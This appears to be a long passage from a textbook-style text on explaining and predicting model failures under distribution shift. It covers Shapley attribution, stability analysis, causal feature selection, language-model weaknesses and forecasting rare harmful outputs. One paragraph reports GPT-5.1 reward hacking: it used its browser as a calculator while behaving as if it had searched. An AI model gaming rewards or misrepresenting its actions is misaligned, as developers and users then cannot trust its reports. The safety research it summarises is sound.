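Two samples from an unchanged process will differ slightly by chance, so an unchanged mechanism would receive a small share. To avoid this, they first test whether each variable is independent of the period, given its direct causes. If the test finds no dependence, they estimate that variable's mechanism from both samples together and give it a share of zero. But the test may miss a real change in a small sample, and the mechanism would then wrongly receive zero.

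### Attribution without a graph

Other methods give up some detail so that they do not need a causal graph. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate changes in the inputs from changes in the outcome given the inputs. The second kind of change is visible only where old and new inputs overlap. They therefore construct a shared distribution that gives most weight to inputs common in both periods:

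s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p and q are the old and new distributions of the inputs. The rise in loss then has three parts: moving from the old inputs to the shared ones, changing the outcome mechanism on the shared inputs, and moving from the shared inputs to the new ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's old cases were 60% young and 40% middle-aged people, and its new cases are 20% young, 40% middle-aged and 40% old. The shared distribution is 43% young and 57% middle-aged. The model's error rate is 10% for young people in both periods, rises from 20% to 25% for middle-aged people, and is 40% for old people.

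| Inputs | Outcome mechanism | Error rate | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 14.0% | |
| Shared | Old | 15.7% | 1.7 points |
| Shared | New | 18.6% | 2.9 points |
| New | New | 28.0% | 9.4 points |

The large final part suggests collecting data on old people. A large first part would suggest reweighting the existing data, and a large middle part would suggest getting new labels or adding inputs.

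Cai and colleagues tested this advice on census data. A model trained on data from West Virginia to predict employment was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. They attributed 6.3 percentage points of the loss to a change in the outcome mechanism and about two to a change in the inputs. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the states. When they added it and retrained the model on the West Virginian data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70% without the need to collect a large new data set there.

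They also used the method to examine a technique that trains a model to represent old and new satellite images similarly. Compared with ordinary training, the technique reduced the drop in accuracy due to changed inputs from 7.4 points to 1.7. But the drop due to a change in the relationship between those representations and the outcome rose from zero to 5.3 points, so the total drop barely changed.

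### Finding the variables that matter

Both of those analyses treat the inputs as a single block. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) adds a second level that ranks individual variables. The method resembles those economists have used since the 1970s to explain income gaps between groups.

At the top level, they divide the inputs into baseline variables, such as demographics, and the rest, such as diagnoses. They then replace three distributions in a fixed order: the baseline variables, the other inputs given the baseline, and the outcome given all inputs. At the second level, they ask how well a hypothetical change in a few variables would reproduce the pattern of losses across groups. Suppose accuracy falls by 30 points among men and 10 among women, and a change in one diagnosis would produce falls of 20 and 10. The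 score for that diagnosis is

1 − (10² + 0²) / (30² + 10²) = 0.90

They calculate such scores for different sets of variables and use Shapley values to give each variable its share.

Feng and colleagues studied a model that predicted hospital readmissions correctly for 70% of general patients but only 53% of patients with heart failure. Most of the loss came from differences in the inputs between the two groups. Nearly every variable's average differed, so comparing averages did little to identify the cause. The study found that two diagnoses related to drugs and substance use contributed most. Clinicians at the hospital considered this plausible because more than 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. The confidence intervals were too wide to show which of the two diagnoses contributed more.

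In a second study, a model that predicted who had public health insurance fell from 84% accuracy in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana. A change in the outcome mechanism accounted for most of the loss, and annual income was clearly the most important variable. Feng and colleagues suggest that the cost of living may explain this, because the same income may buy more in one state than in the other.

The fixed order at the top level affects the answer. Applied to the worked example with exact distributions, the three methods divide the same rise of 1.25 in three ways:

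| Method | Inputs | Outcome mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (average over orders) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Feng and colleagues (inputs first) | 0 | 1.25 |
| Cai and colleagues (shared inputs) | 0.85 | 0.40 |

All of these are valid. Feng and colleagues measure the change in slope at the new inputs, where it reduces accuracy the most, while Cai and colleagues measure it at inputs common to both periods.

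### Missing variables, overlap and labels

The census example shows why Zhang and colleagues assume that every variable is observed. When education was missing from the data, a difference in education levels looked like a difference in how employment depends on the inputs. An analyst cannot tell from the data alone that a missing variable is responsible, and so has to think of education and then find data on it.

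The reweighting in Zhang and colleagues' method also requires overlapping support. Cai and colleagues relax this condition by separating out the rise in loss that comes from unfamiliar inputs, but they still need some overlap. Their method also works only for losses that are averages over cases, so it cannot directly explain a fall in F1.

All of these methods for explaining a loss need labels from both periods, so the lender would have to wait 90 days for a full attribution. If the inputs cause the outcome, it could calculate part of the answer sooner, because valuing a coalition of only input mechanisms requires no new labels. In the worked example, this would show that the change in inputs was harmless by itself, but not how much harm it does in combination with the new slope.

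Even after the labels arrive, there may be too few to estimate the shares accurately. Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation in which the outcome mechanism's true share was 0.17. Their estimates were typically off by about 0.18 with 1,000 cases, more than the share itself, and by about 0.04 with 50,000. The intensive care study had only 250 Southern patients, so its shares are probably quite uncertain.

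### Are Shapley shares causes?

Even a perfectly estimated share may not equal the benefit of any repair. In the worked example, the loss would fall by 1.00 if the mean of X returned to 0, but the inputs' share is 0.50. The loss would fall by 1.25 if the engineer updated the model to the new slope, but the outcome mechanism's share is 0.75.

The gap arises because the two changes interact. The new slope alone causes 0.25 of the loss of accuracy, the new inputs alone cause none, and the remaining 1.00 appears only when both are present. The Shapley value splits that 1.00 equally, but the data-generating process does not determine how much of it to attribute to each change.

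The shares also depend on how finely the graph divides the process. Suppose the mean of X moved from 0 to 2 because two causes each added 1. If the engineer includes both causes in the graph, there are three mechanisms, and the share of the outcome mechanism falls from 0.75 to 0.67, even though the data and the model are the same under either graph.

Budhathoki and colleagues recognise that replacing mechanisms in one chosen order leaves an attribution "in danger of becoming arbitrary". Their reply is that the Shapley value treats all orders alike. It is also the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

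- The shares add up to the total.
- Mechanisms that contribute equally to every coalition receive equal shares.
- A mechanism that never makes a difference receives nothing.
- If the analyst adds two measures together, each mechanism's shares add together too.

This is a good argument for preferring the Shapley value to other ways of dividing a total, but it does not show that the total has a true division. The requirement that the shares add up to the total is a convention, and the effects of separate repairs need not meet it. In the worked example, those effects add up to 2.25, while the total rise is 1.25.

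If the graph is right, the expected loss in each hybrid world is still a causal prediction about what would happen if only certain mechanisms changed, and that prediction can be true or false. The engineer needs the convention only to average the results. With two or three mechanisms, she can instead report the loss in every hybrid world, as in the table for the worked example.

Budhathoki and colleagues argue that assigning each mechanism a share of the shift is useful in practice. In a large supply chain, some mechanisms are always changing, and nobody has time to investigate them all, so the shares help people choose a few. Leest and colleagues use such shares similarly in their 2025 proposal for causal system maps, which can work with Shapley values or other attribution methods. If most of the shift is attributed to one node of the map, the engineers look there first. If it is spread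 over several nodes, they investigate these in parallel.

A rough ranking is enough for that purpose. To choose between repairs, the engineer needs to estimate how well the model would perform after each one. The counterfactual tests on the streaming service's data provided such estimates for pipeline faults.

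## Judging before deployment which changes would break a model

Attribution explains why a model's loss has risen, so it cannot be used before deployment. At that stage, nobody can list every event that might make the model fail, but an engineer who knows the data-generating process can ask which mechanism would have to change, and by how much, for the error rate to exceed the tolerance.

### The clinic's breaking points

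The clinic's model predicts the condition whenever the test is positive. Let q be the share of patients who have the condition, m the share of those cases that the test misses, and f the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. Then

error rate = q × m + (1 − q) × f

At the start, q is 10%, m is 20% and f is 10%, which gives an error rate of 11%. Suppose the clinic will accept an error rate of up to 20%. The engineer can vary one number at a time and find the value at which the error rate exceeds 20%.

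| What changes | Error rate | Exceeds 20% when |
|---|---|---|
| How common the condition is (q) | 0.10 + 0.10q | Never |
| Share of cases missed (m) | 0.09 + 0.10m | Never |
| Share of healthy people flagged (f) | 0.02 + 0.90f | f is above 20% |

Even if every patient had the condition, the error rate would only reach 20%, because the test would still catch 80% of them. The test is more vulnerable to a rise in false alarms, because doubling their rate would be enough to make it fail.

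The second row shows a flaw in the limit. A test that missed every case would still have an error rate of 19%, because so few patients have the condition. A clinic that worries more about missed cases than about false alarms needs a separate limit on m.

Changes can also combine. In an outbreak that raised q to 30%, the error rate would exceed 20% once the test missed more than 43% of cases. The first row also assumes that the test's own rates stay fixed, but they would change if q rose because other clinics referred people who had tested positive. The error rate would then exceed 20% once more than 35% of tests were positive.

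The engineer can take these figures to the kit manufacturer, who could not have told her whether the model would fail but may know whether any batch has ever flagged a fifth of healthy people. The clinic can also test each new batch on samples from people it knows to be healthy before using it on patients.

### Searching for the worst change

Algebra is enough for three numbers, but for a model with many inputs, engineers can use stability analysis, a search for the change in a chosen mechanism that would reduce the model's performance most. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) presents a version that needs only the reference data.

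The engineer first decides what may change. She sorts the variables into those whose distribution stays fixed (Z), those whose mechanism may change (W) and the rest (V), which respond to the others as before:

P(Z, W, V) = P(Z) × P(W | Z) × P(V | W, Z)

Only the middle factor changes. For example, if the concern is that doctors elsewhere order a blood test more or less often, W is whether the doctor orders the test, and Z includes the patient's demographics and whether the patient has the disease.

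She then chooses a share s of the reference patients, such as half. The search finds the half on whom the model does worst, choosing patients only by W and Z and taking the same share from every group with the same Z. In symbols, it finds

max over h of E[h(W, Z) × μ(W, Z)] / s, subject to E[h(W, Z) | Z] = s

Here μ is the model's average loss among patients with given values of W and Z, and h, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of those patients the search selects. The constraint prevents the search from just picking older or sicker people.

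Suppose doctors test 20% of a group of similar patients. The model is wrong about 15% of the tested patients and 5% of the others, or 7% overall. The worst half contains all the tested patients plus enough untested ones to complete it, so 40% of its patients are tested and its error rate is 9%. A smaller s permits a more extreme change.

Subbaswamy and colleagues applied the method to a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in emergency patients. They analyzed data from 10,000 patients at one hospital and checked the result at a second hospital in the same network. The hospitals had similar patients, but doctors ordered a laboratory test for 11% of patients at the first hospital and 23% at the second. Among the 39% of the first hospital's patients for whom the method estimated the model would perform worst, the ordering rate was also 23%. The model's estimated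 accuracy on those patients roughly matched its actual accuracy at the second hospital.

The search also found that the model did worst where doctors tested widely instead of selectively, so that a test order carried less information about who was ill. Doubling the ordering rate lowered accuracy only slightly, but accuracy can hide serious failures here. Only 2.1% of patients had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be right 97.9% of the time. The close match at the second hospital is also a single result, and a worst-case estimate is only a lower bound on the true accuracy.

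*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) points out that the worst subgroup may be one that no hospital would produce. In the paper's simulation, doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. If the subgroup makes up less than 27% of all patients, it can consist entirely of healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who were not.

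They limit the change in the mechanism instead. The log-odds of a test are the logarithm of the chance that a doctor orders it divided by the chance that she does not. Adding an amount δ to the log-odds shifts the mechanism smoothly: with δ = 1, the testing rate rises from 27% to 50% for healthy patients and from 73% to 88% for sick ones. The engineer can allow a separate δ for each group, and the search finds

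max over ‖δ‖ ≤ λ of E_δ[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where E_δ is the average in the shifted world and λ caps the overall size of the change. This maximum is hard to compute exactly, so Thams and colleagues approximate the loss for small changes by a quadratic:

E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E[ℓ] + g·δ + ½ δ·Hδ

The vector g measures how fast the loss starts to rise as each part of the mechanism changes, and the matrix H measures how that rate changes. The engineer can estimate both from reference data.

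Researchers tested this on a model that classifies gender from photographs of faces. A neural network generated the photographs from a known causal graph, so the researchers could produce photographs under each shift and measure the model's actual loss of accuracy. When the search could slightly change 31 conditional probabilities, it found shifts that cut accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. A typical one reduced accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. Among other changes, it raised the share of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered the share of young men who were bald from 37.8% to 21.4%. When the limit on the size of the shift was four times as large, accuracy fell by about 23 points.

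Both methods test only the changes the engineer chooses to consider. If she searches only over changes in test ordering, she will not discover that a batch of kits is faulty, so a reassuring result may only mean that she left out the dangerous mechanism. Both methods also need overlapping support, meaning that the available data must include the kinds of cases the model would face after the change. As Subbaswamy and colleagues note, an engineer cannot use data from an emergency department to determine how a model would perform in intensive care.

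### Features that accompany the outcome

The face classifier evidently used baldness to predict gender. A feature can predict an outcome without causing it, either because the outcome affects the feature or because something else affects both. For example, doctors order tests for patients who seem ill, so the fact that a test was ordered predicts disease, whatever the result.

Ordinary training gives weight to any feature that reduces the loss on past data, even if the feature doesn't cause the outcome. Errors in measuring the true causes make a model more likely to rely on such non-causal features, as *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) shows for linear models. For example, household heating might depend only on how cold it is, and an energy supplier might have an imprecise thermometer but also know how many lorries the council has sent out to salt the roads.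 Cold weather brings the lorries out, but they have no effect on heating.

Suppose the cold has a variance of 1, and the thermometer reading and the lorry count each equal the cold plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The best linear prediction of the cold is a third of the reading plus a third of the lorry count, and its average squared error is 0.33. With the thermometer alone, the lowest error the supplier can achieve is 0.50. If the thermometer measured the cold perfectly, adding the lorry count would not improve the prediction.

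If the council then sent out equally variable numbers of lorries without regard to the weather, the error of the model that uses both would rise to 0.78, while the thermometer model would stay at 0.50. For a partial change, let ρ be the remaining strength of the link between cold and lorries, from 1 (unchanged) to 0 (gone). If the spread of lorry counts stays the same, the error of the model with both inputs is

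(7 − 4ρ) / 9

This is below 0.50 as long as ρ is above 0.625, so the supplier would have been better off without the lorries only if the link lost more than a third of its strength.

Thams and colleagues cite research showing that models can recognise a patient's race from medical images. If a disease was more common in one racial group at the training hospital, a model could use race as evidence for it and would overestimate that group's risk at a hospital where the disease was equally common in all groups. Thams and colleagues note that depending on race may be ethically wrong even if the model remains accurate under small shifts.

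### The argument for using only causes

One proposed safeguard is to give the model nothing but the causes of the outcome. It rests on invariance. A relation is invariant if it holds across environments, such as different hospitals, countries or years. For an outcome Y and its direct causes C, this means

P(Y | C) is the same in every environment

The argument that a model built on this relation will keep working has five premises:

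1. The outcome depends on its direct causes through a definite mechanism.
2. That mechanism stays the same when other mechanisms change.
3. The model's inputs include all the direct causes, accurately measured.
4. The new environment differs from the old one only in those other mechanisms.
5. The model has learned the mechanism correctly for every input it will meet.

If all five hold, the model's predictions remain the best possible from those causes. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the guarantee that follows. Let Q range over every environment that changes to the inputs could create, however large. Then

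E_new[ℓ(f_causal)] ≤ min over f of max over Q of E_Q[ℓ(f)]

The causal model's loss in the new environment is no greater than the worst-case loss of any other model. Another model may still do better in the environment that actually occurs. For example, the model that uses the lorry count does better until the link has weakened considerably.

The error rate can also change while the guarantee holds. Moving the supplier's houses uphill lowered the expected loss, and moving them downhill would have raised it, even though temperature had the same effect on heating as before.

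Premise 4 rules out some ordinary events. The clinic's test result is an effect of the condition, so a causes-only model could not use it. Suppose age is the only recorded cause and no age group has more than a 50% chance of having the condition. The model would predict that everyone is healthy and be wrong 10% of the time, slightly better than the test. In an outbreak among 30% of patients, it would be wrong 30% of the time, compared with 13% for the test. The outbreak changes the mechanism that produces the condition but not the one that produces the test result.

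An engineer who knows which mechanisms may change can therefore be more selective. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) represents possible changes as particular arrows in the causal graph, and tests whether a prediction depends on a path that those changes make unstable. By this test, the clinic could keep its diagnostic test as an input if it feared an outbreak, but would have to reconsider using it if it feared faulty test kits.

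The argument holds in simulations that satisfy its premises. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) compared lung cancer models that used only causal inputs, smoking and diet, with models that also used lung volume. The models with all three inputs did slightly better on new data like their training data, but the causal models did better on data from a simulated randomised trial.

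### Sixteen tests on real data

Nastl and Hardt tested the argument on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Most came from the benchmark in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt, 2023), which uses data with natural divisions, such as states or hospitals. For each task, Nastl and Hardt trained models on some populations and tested them on another.

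They used published research and expert advice to sort the features. "Causal" features almost certainly affect the outcome, with little chance that the outcome affects them. A wider "arguably causal" set adds features that plausibly affect the outcome, or that may both affect it and be affected by it. For predicting diabetes, for example, they classed 4 of 25 features as causal, including education and former smoking, and 6 as effects, including high blood pressure. They classed obesity and diet as arguably causal because people with diabetes often change how they eat.

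Models with all features had the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, on both familiar and new populations. They also tended to lose less accuracy than the causal models when moved to a new population, and the difference was significant in seven tasks. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone. Even adding effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy on the new population in all five tasks where the researchers could try it.

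Algorithms that try to learn invariant relations from several populations did no better than standard models that used the arguably causal features. Causal discovery rarely helped, since one widely used algorithm identified causes in only 4 of 14 tasks. In the unemployment task, it classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause, but Nastl and Hardt consider this a result of being unemployed.

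The comparison put the causal models at a disadvantage. For deaths in hospital, the causal set had 5 features and the full set had 7,491, so premise 3 almost certainly failed. Nastl and Hardt accept that their cautious selection may have left out real causes. They question whether data like these ever meet the theory's assumptions, but they do not dispute the theory itself. They argue that its supporters now need to produce real benchmarks where causal methods perform better.

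They also question premise 2, because an effect can be causal and still differ from place to place. Smaller classes seem to have improved results much more in Tennessee than in California, and social scientists regard such variation as normal.

### The replies

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the tasks where the causal models had lost by the most. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in predicting income, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between populations. For many non-causal features, that relation barely changed. On their reading, either the labels were wrong or unrecorded variables were interfering, so the experiment showed that the assumptions had failed and did not test what happens when they hold.

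They then simulated data in which the premises do hold for one feature, x:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

In training, s is 1. When s was also 1 in the new data, the model with all features won. When s was −1, which reverses the relation between r and y, the model with only x won. To put illustrative numbers on it, let r be a single feature with a variance of 1, unrelated to x, and let b and the variance of the noise both be 1. The squared error of the full model then goes from 1 to 5, while that of the causal model is 2 in both cases. (The equation generates y from r, which is how one would normally write a cause, so the simulation really compares a stable influence with an unstable one.)

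This reply defends the theory but is little help to an engineer who has to choose features in advance. Careful people with access to the research tried to identify the causes, and they could not tell from the label "causal" which relations would last. To check whether mislabelling explained their result, Nastl and Hardt tried 500 random sets of features for each task. Only a few sets, all in one task, did significantly better than the full set. But 25 features can form more than 33 million sets, so they could easily have missed a better one.

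*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) explains the same findings by hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded variable affects both the inputs and the outcome. For example, larger houses may use more heating within each of two towns, but the cold town has small houses that use a lot and the warm town has large houses that use little. A model that sees only house size will learn from the pooled data that larger houses use less heating, even though size is a real cause of heating use. Adding local snow tyre sales as an input would help to correct this because they stand in for the missing climate data, although they have no effect on heating use themselves.

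If the hidden variable's distribution changes between populations, P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) can all change at once. Reddy and colleagues prove that good prediction then requires learning how the relation between X and Y differs between environments, as well as what the environments share. *When Shifts Happen*, a 2026 conference presentation of this work, reports the accuracy of several methods on new populations, using Nastl and Hardt's groups of features.

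| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

Invariant risk minimisation, a method designed to find relations that hold across environments, performed worst with every feature set. For the other two methods, the trees and the neural network, nearly all the improvement came from adding the arguably causal features. Adding the remaining features raised the trees' result by 0.3 points and lowered the neural network's by 0.5. The narrow causal sets may therefore have performed worse mainly because they omitted real causes, although some arguably causal features could be effects instead.

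Another defence of causal methods is that these comparisons measure average accuracy, while the theory only guarantees protection in the worst environment. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that a causally motivated method was only competitive on average across real data sets but had the best accuracy in the worst environment. Nastl and Hardt found no such advantage for the causal methods they tried, which did not include TCRI.

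### How often the relation itself changes

Whether premise 4 is realistic depends on what usually changes between real populations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied this with WhyShift, a benchmark of natural shifts across places, times and demographic groups in five tabular data sets. They evaluated 86,000 model configurations and found that changes in P(Y | X) were the most common kind. Performance dropped significantly between 169 pairs of populations, and they attributed 80% of these drops mainly to such a change.

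That figure covers only harmful shifts in a few data sets, many of them about American households. It also depends on which variables the data include. Some of the 80% may come from stable mechanisms with unrecorded causes, as with the missing education data in the census example. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) extended the evidence to 7,650 shifts between places and tried to make up for missing variables by giving models written background information about each place.

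The WhyShift result seems to conflict with Nastl and Hardt's suggested explanation for the success of all features, but they could both be right. Nastl and Hardt observe that if populations differ only in their mix of people, the best classifier for one is the best for all, so the engineer should build the most accurate model she can. The most accurate classifier can also stay the same when P(Y | X) changes. If the chance that a certain kind of person has a low income falls from 70% to 60%, "low income" is still the better prediction, but it is wrong 40% of the time instead of 30%. Choosing different features might not have prevented that loss of accuracy.

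Nastl and Hardt themselves consider causal methods more promising for the change of records system at Beth Israel Deaconess, where people knew what had changed. The supplier could use the same kind of knowledge to decide whether to drop the lorry count. If the council plans to salt the roads on fixed days regardless of the forecast, the supplier should drop the count before the new schedule begins. If the council has no such plan, the supplier should keep it, because dropping it would raise the average error from 0.33 to 0.50 to guard against a change that nobody expects.

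## Predicting language model failures from training text and use

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It learns from a vast collection of documents and then receives requests of almost any kind, whereas the energy supplier's model has one input and one task. Two data-generating processes therefore affect how often a language model fails: people writing the text it learns from, and users writing the requests it answers. Knowledge of the text can suggest which requests the model will handle badly, while knowledge of the requests helps developers estimate how often it will fail after release.

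### Rare tasks and improbable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that one can predict a system's weaknesses from the problem it was shaped to solve. They compared such weaknesses to back pain in humans, whose spines evolved for walking on four legs. Language models learned to predict the next word of internet text, so they should do worse on tasks that are rare in that text and on questions whose correct answer is an improbable string of words. Improbable inputs should also cause errors, but fewer. The paper predicted these effects even for tasks where probability is irrelevant, such as decoding a cipher in which each message has exactly one solution.

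The argument about improbable answers uses Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output)

Suppose a model has to decode a message that reads "I will not give up even for a monument". Suppose also, with numbers invented for illustration, that the coded message fits "monument" 20 times as well as "moment", but "moment" is 100 times as common at the end of such a sentence. The model would then favour "moment" by five to one. If it had learned the cipher perfectly, the message would not fit "moment" at all, so word frequency would make no difference. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, did end the decoded sentence with "moment". McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if they came from this calculation, not that models carry it out.

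### What GPT-4 got wrong in 2023

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is a natural textbook example. GPT-4 correctly decoded 82% of ordinary sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and at least 50% with a shift of 13. It scored below 3% with all other shifts, including 2% with a shift of 2. Shifting by two letters is no harder than shifting by three, so the difficulty of the task cannot explain the gap between those two scores.

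The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on other pairs of tasks. In the first two rows, the probable answers were sentences from a news site, and the improbable ones were jumbled strings of words.

| Task | Common task or probable answer | Rare task or improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put a reversed list of words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32, or by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% | 0% |
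| Sort words alphabetically, or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Join the first letters of words, or the second letters | 76% | 3% |

The common formula in the third row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so many web pages contain examples of it, while the rare formula has no special use.

The theory also predicted no gap between tasks that are about equally common. Web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but they mention ascending and descending order about equally often. When GPT-4 sorted numbers, it scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

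Frequency did not always predict how well GPT-4 performed. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, a public collection of web text, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues had to use public collections as a guide to GPT-4's training data, which may have contained a different mix of documents.

They claimed that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models cannot do them. Most of their prompts asked directly for an answer, although models often do much better when told to work step by step. The percentages therefore show how one model from 2023 performed under simple conditions.

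### The same tests on a reasoning model

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding good results) to write out its reasoning before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave it some of the same tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). The model was much more accurate than earlier ones, but its accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

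On the original tests, the effect of task rarity had mostly disappeared: o1 did about as well on the rare version of each task as on the common one. But its scores were so high that a difference might not have shown, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was again better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the coded sentences were improbable, it decoded them better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

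The length of o1's hidden reasoning provided further evidence. The model used far more tokens to join second letters than first letters, though its accuracy was almost the same (99.9% and 100%). A user who looked only at accuracy would have missed this difference, which matters because longer reasoning takes more time and money.

These tests date from 2024 and do not show which of the effects remain in 2026 models. If any do, the results suggest looking for them in tasks hard enough to cause errors and in the length of the reasoning.

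### Training after the text

Developers first train a modern language model to predict internet text. They then train it on people's judgements of which answers are better, and on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. McCoy and colleagues left this additional training out of their 2023 analysis because it was much shorter. They later concluded from the o1 results that a full analysis has to include every kind of training a system has had.

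Later training weakens predictions from text frequency because developers can choose what a model is trained on. Web text contains about 60 examples of a shift of 13 for every example of a shift of 2. Suppose a model has been trained on 6,000 examples of the first and 100 of the second, and its developers then generate 1,000 exercises for each. The ratio falls from 60 to about 6. This calculation crudely treats every example as equally useful, but it shows how quickly further training can make a rare task familiar. An outsider who counts web pages would not know about the exercises.

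It is unclear how much of o1's improvement came from such practice, because o1 also writes out its reasoning, which had already helped older models. McCoy and colleagues give two possible reasons why o1 is still sensitive to probability: each step of its reasoning is itself generated text, and it may prefer lines of reasoning that lead to plausible answers. They suggest that running computer code might avoid the problem, because a correct decoding program works equally well for any shift and any sentence.

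Later training can also create failures that nobody would predict from the text. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI's researchers call this "calculator hacking" and class it as reward hacking, which means earning rewards in training without doing what the developers intended. Predicting such a failure requires knowing what the training rewarded.

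### Where the training data end

A model's training text stops at a cut-off date. If a government changes a tax rate after that date, questions about that rate have a new correct answer, which is a concept shift. The model will give the old rate unless it can look up the new one or a user supplies it. This failure is unusually easy to predict because the developer knows the cut-off and can list the kinds of facts that change, such as prices, laws, office-holders and software versions.

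A model may also get a fact wrong if it changed shortly before the cut-off, because text stating the old fact has accumulated for years. Suppose 500 pages a month mention the tax rate, the old rate lasted ten years, and the new one came in two months before the cut-off. The training text then contains 60,000 pages with the old rate and 1,000 with the new one. By the argument about probable answers, the model may give the old rate even though its training text includes the new one.

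A developer can check for this by grouping test questions by the date their answers last changed. If accuracy is lower for answers that changed in the final months before the cut-off, the model should look up such facts even though they fall within its training period. Later training may use newer material, so different kinds of knowledge can end at different dates.

### Forecasting rare failures from test scores

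The other data-generating process is users writing requests, and no test can cover every request they might write. If a model fails on one request in a million, a test of 1,000 requests will almost certainly find no failures, but ten million requests from users will produce about ten.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test request by working out its probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. A model can give different answers to the same request, so this probability may be above zero even if the first answer is harmless. Researchers can sometimes calculate it directly, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Otherwise, they can estimate it by sampling many answers.

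The method looks at how the probability grows among the riskiest requests. Let Q(n) be the level that one request in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n is multiplied by ten. For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of requests each have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest 0.1% at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. In base-10 logarithms, −log Q(n) has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Continuing the pattern gives

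| One request in | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Chance of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2% |

Researchers convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, gives conditions under which the logarithm of the share of requests above a score falls linearly as the score rises.

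A low probability for each request can still add up to a high overall risk. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

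The largest deployment they simulated was far smaller than a real one, which may involve billions of requests. They also assumed that the test requests and the later ones came from the same distribution.

### Kinds of request missing from the test

Even if that assumption holds, a small test may contain no example of a rare but dangerous kind of request. In the example above, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 requests was 2%. Suppose one request in 10,000 uses a trick that makes the model fail 60% of the time. A test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing no such request, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about ten. The highest test scores would then all come from ordinary requests, and they could lie on a perfectly straight line with no sign that the forecast is too low.

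Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, divide the forecast's error into parts:

forecast − actual worst score = T + C − G + remainder

T arises because the scores in the small test vary by chance, and its average usually makes the forecast too high. C arises if the true relationship is curved instead of straight, and it can make the forecast too high or too low. G is zero unless deployment contains a dangerous kind of request that the test missed, in which case it lowers the forecast and can outweigh the tendency to overestimate.

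They also considered cases where the test and the deployment have different distributions. Two distributions can be almost identical overall, yet their most extreme scores can differ by any amount if the deployment is large enough. A standard check that the test requests resemble real ones may therefore be little help in predicting the worst case.

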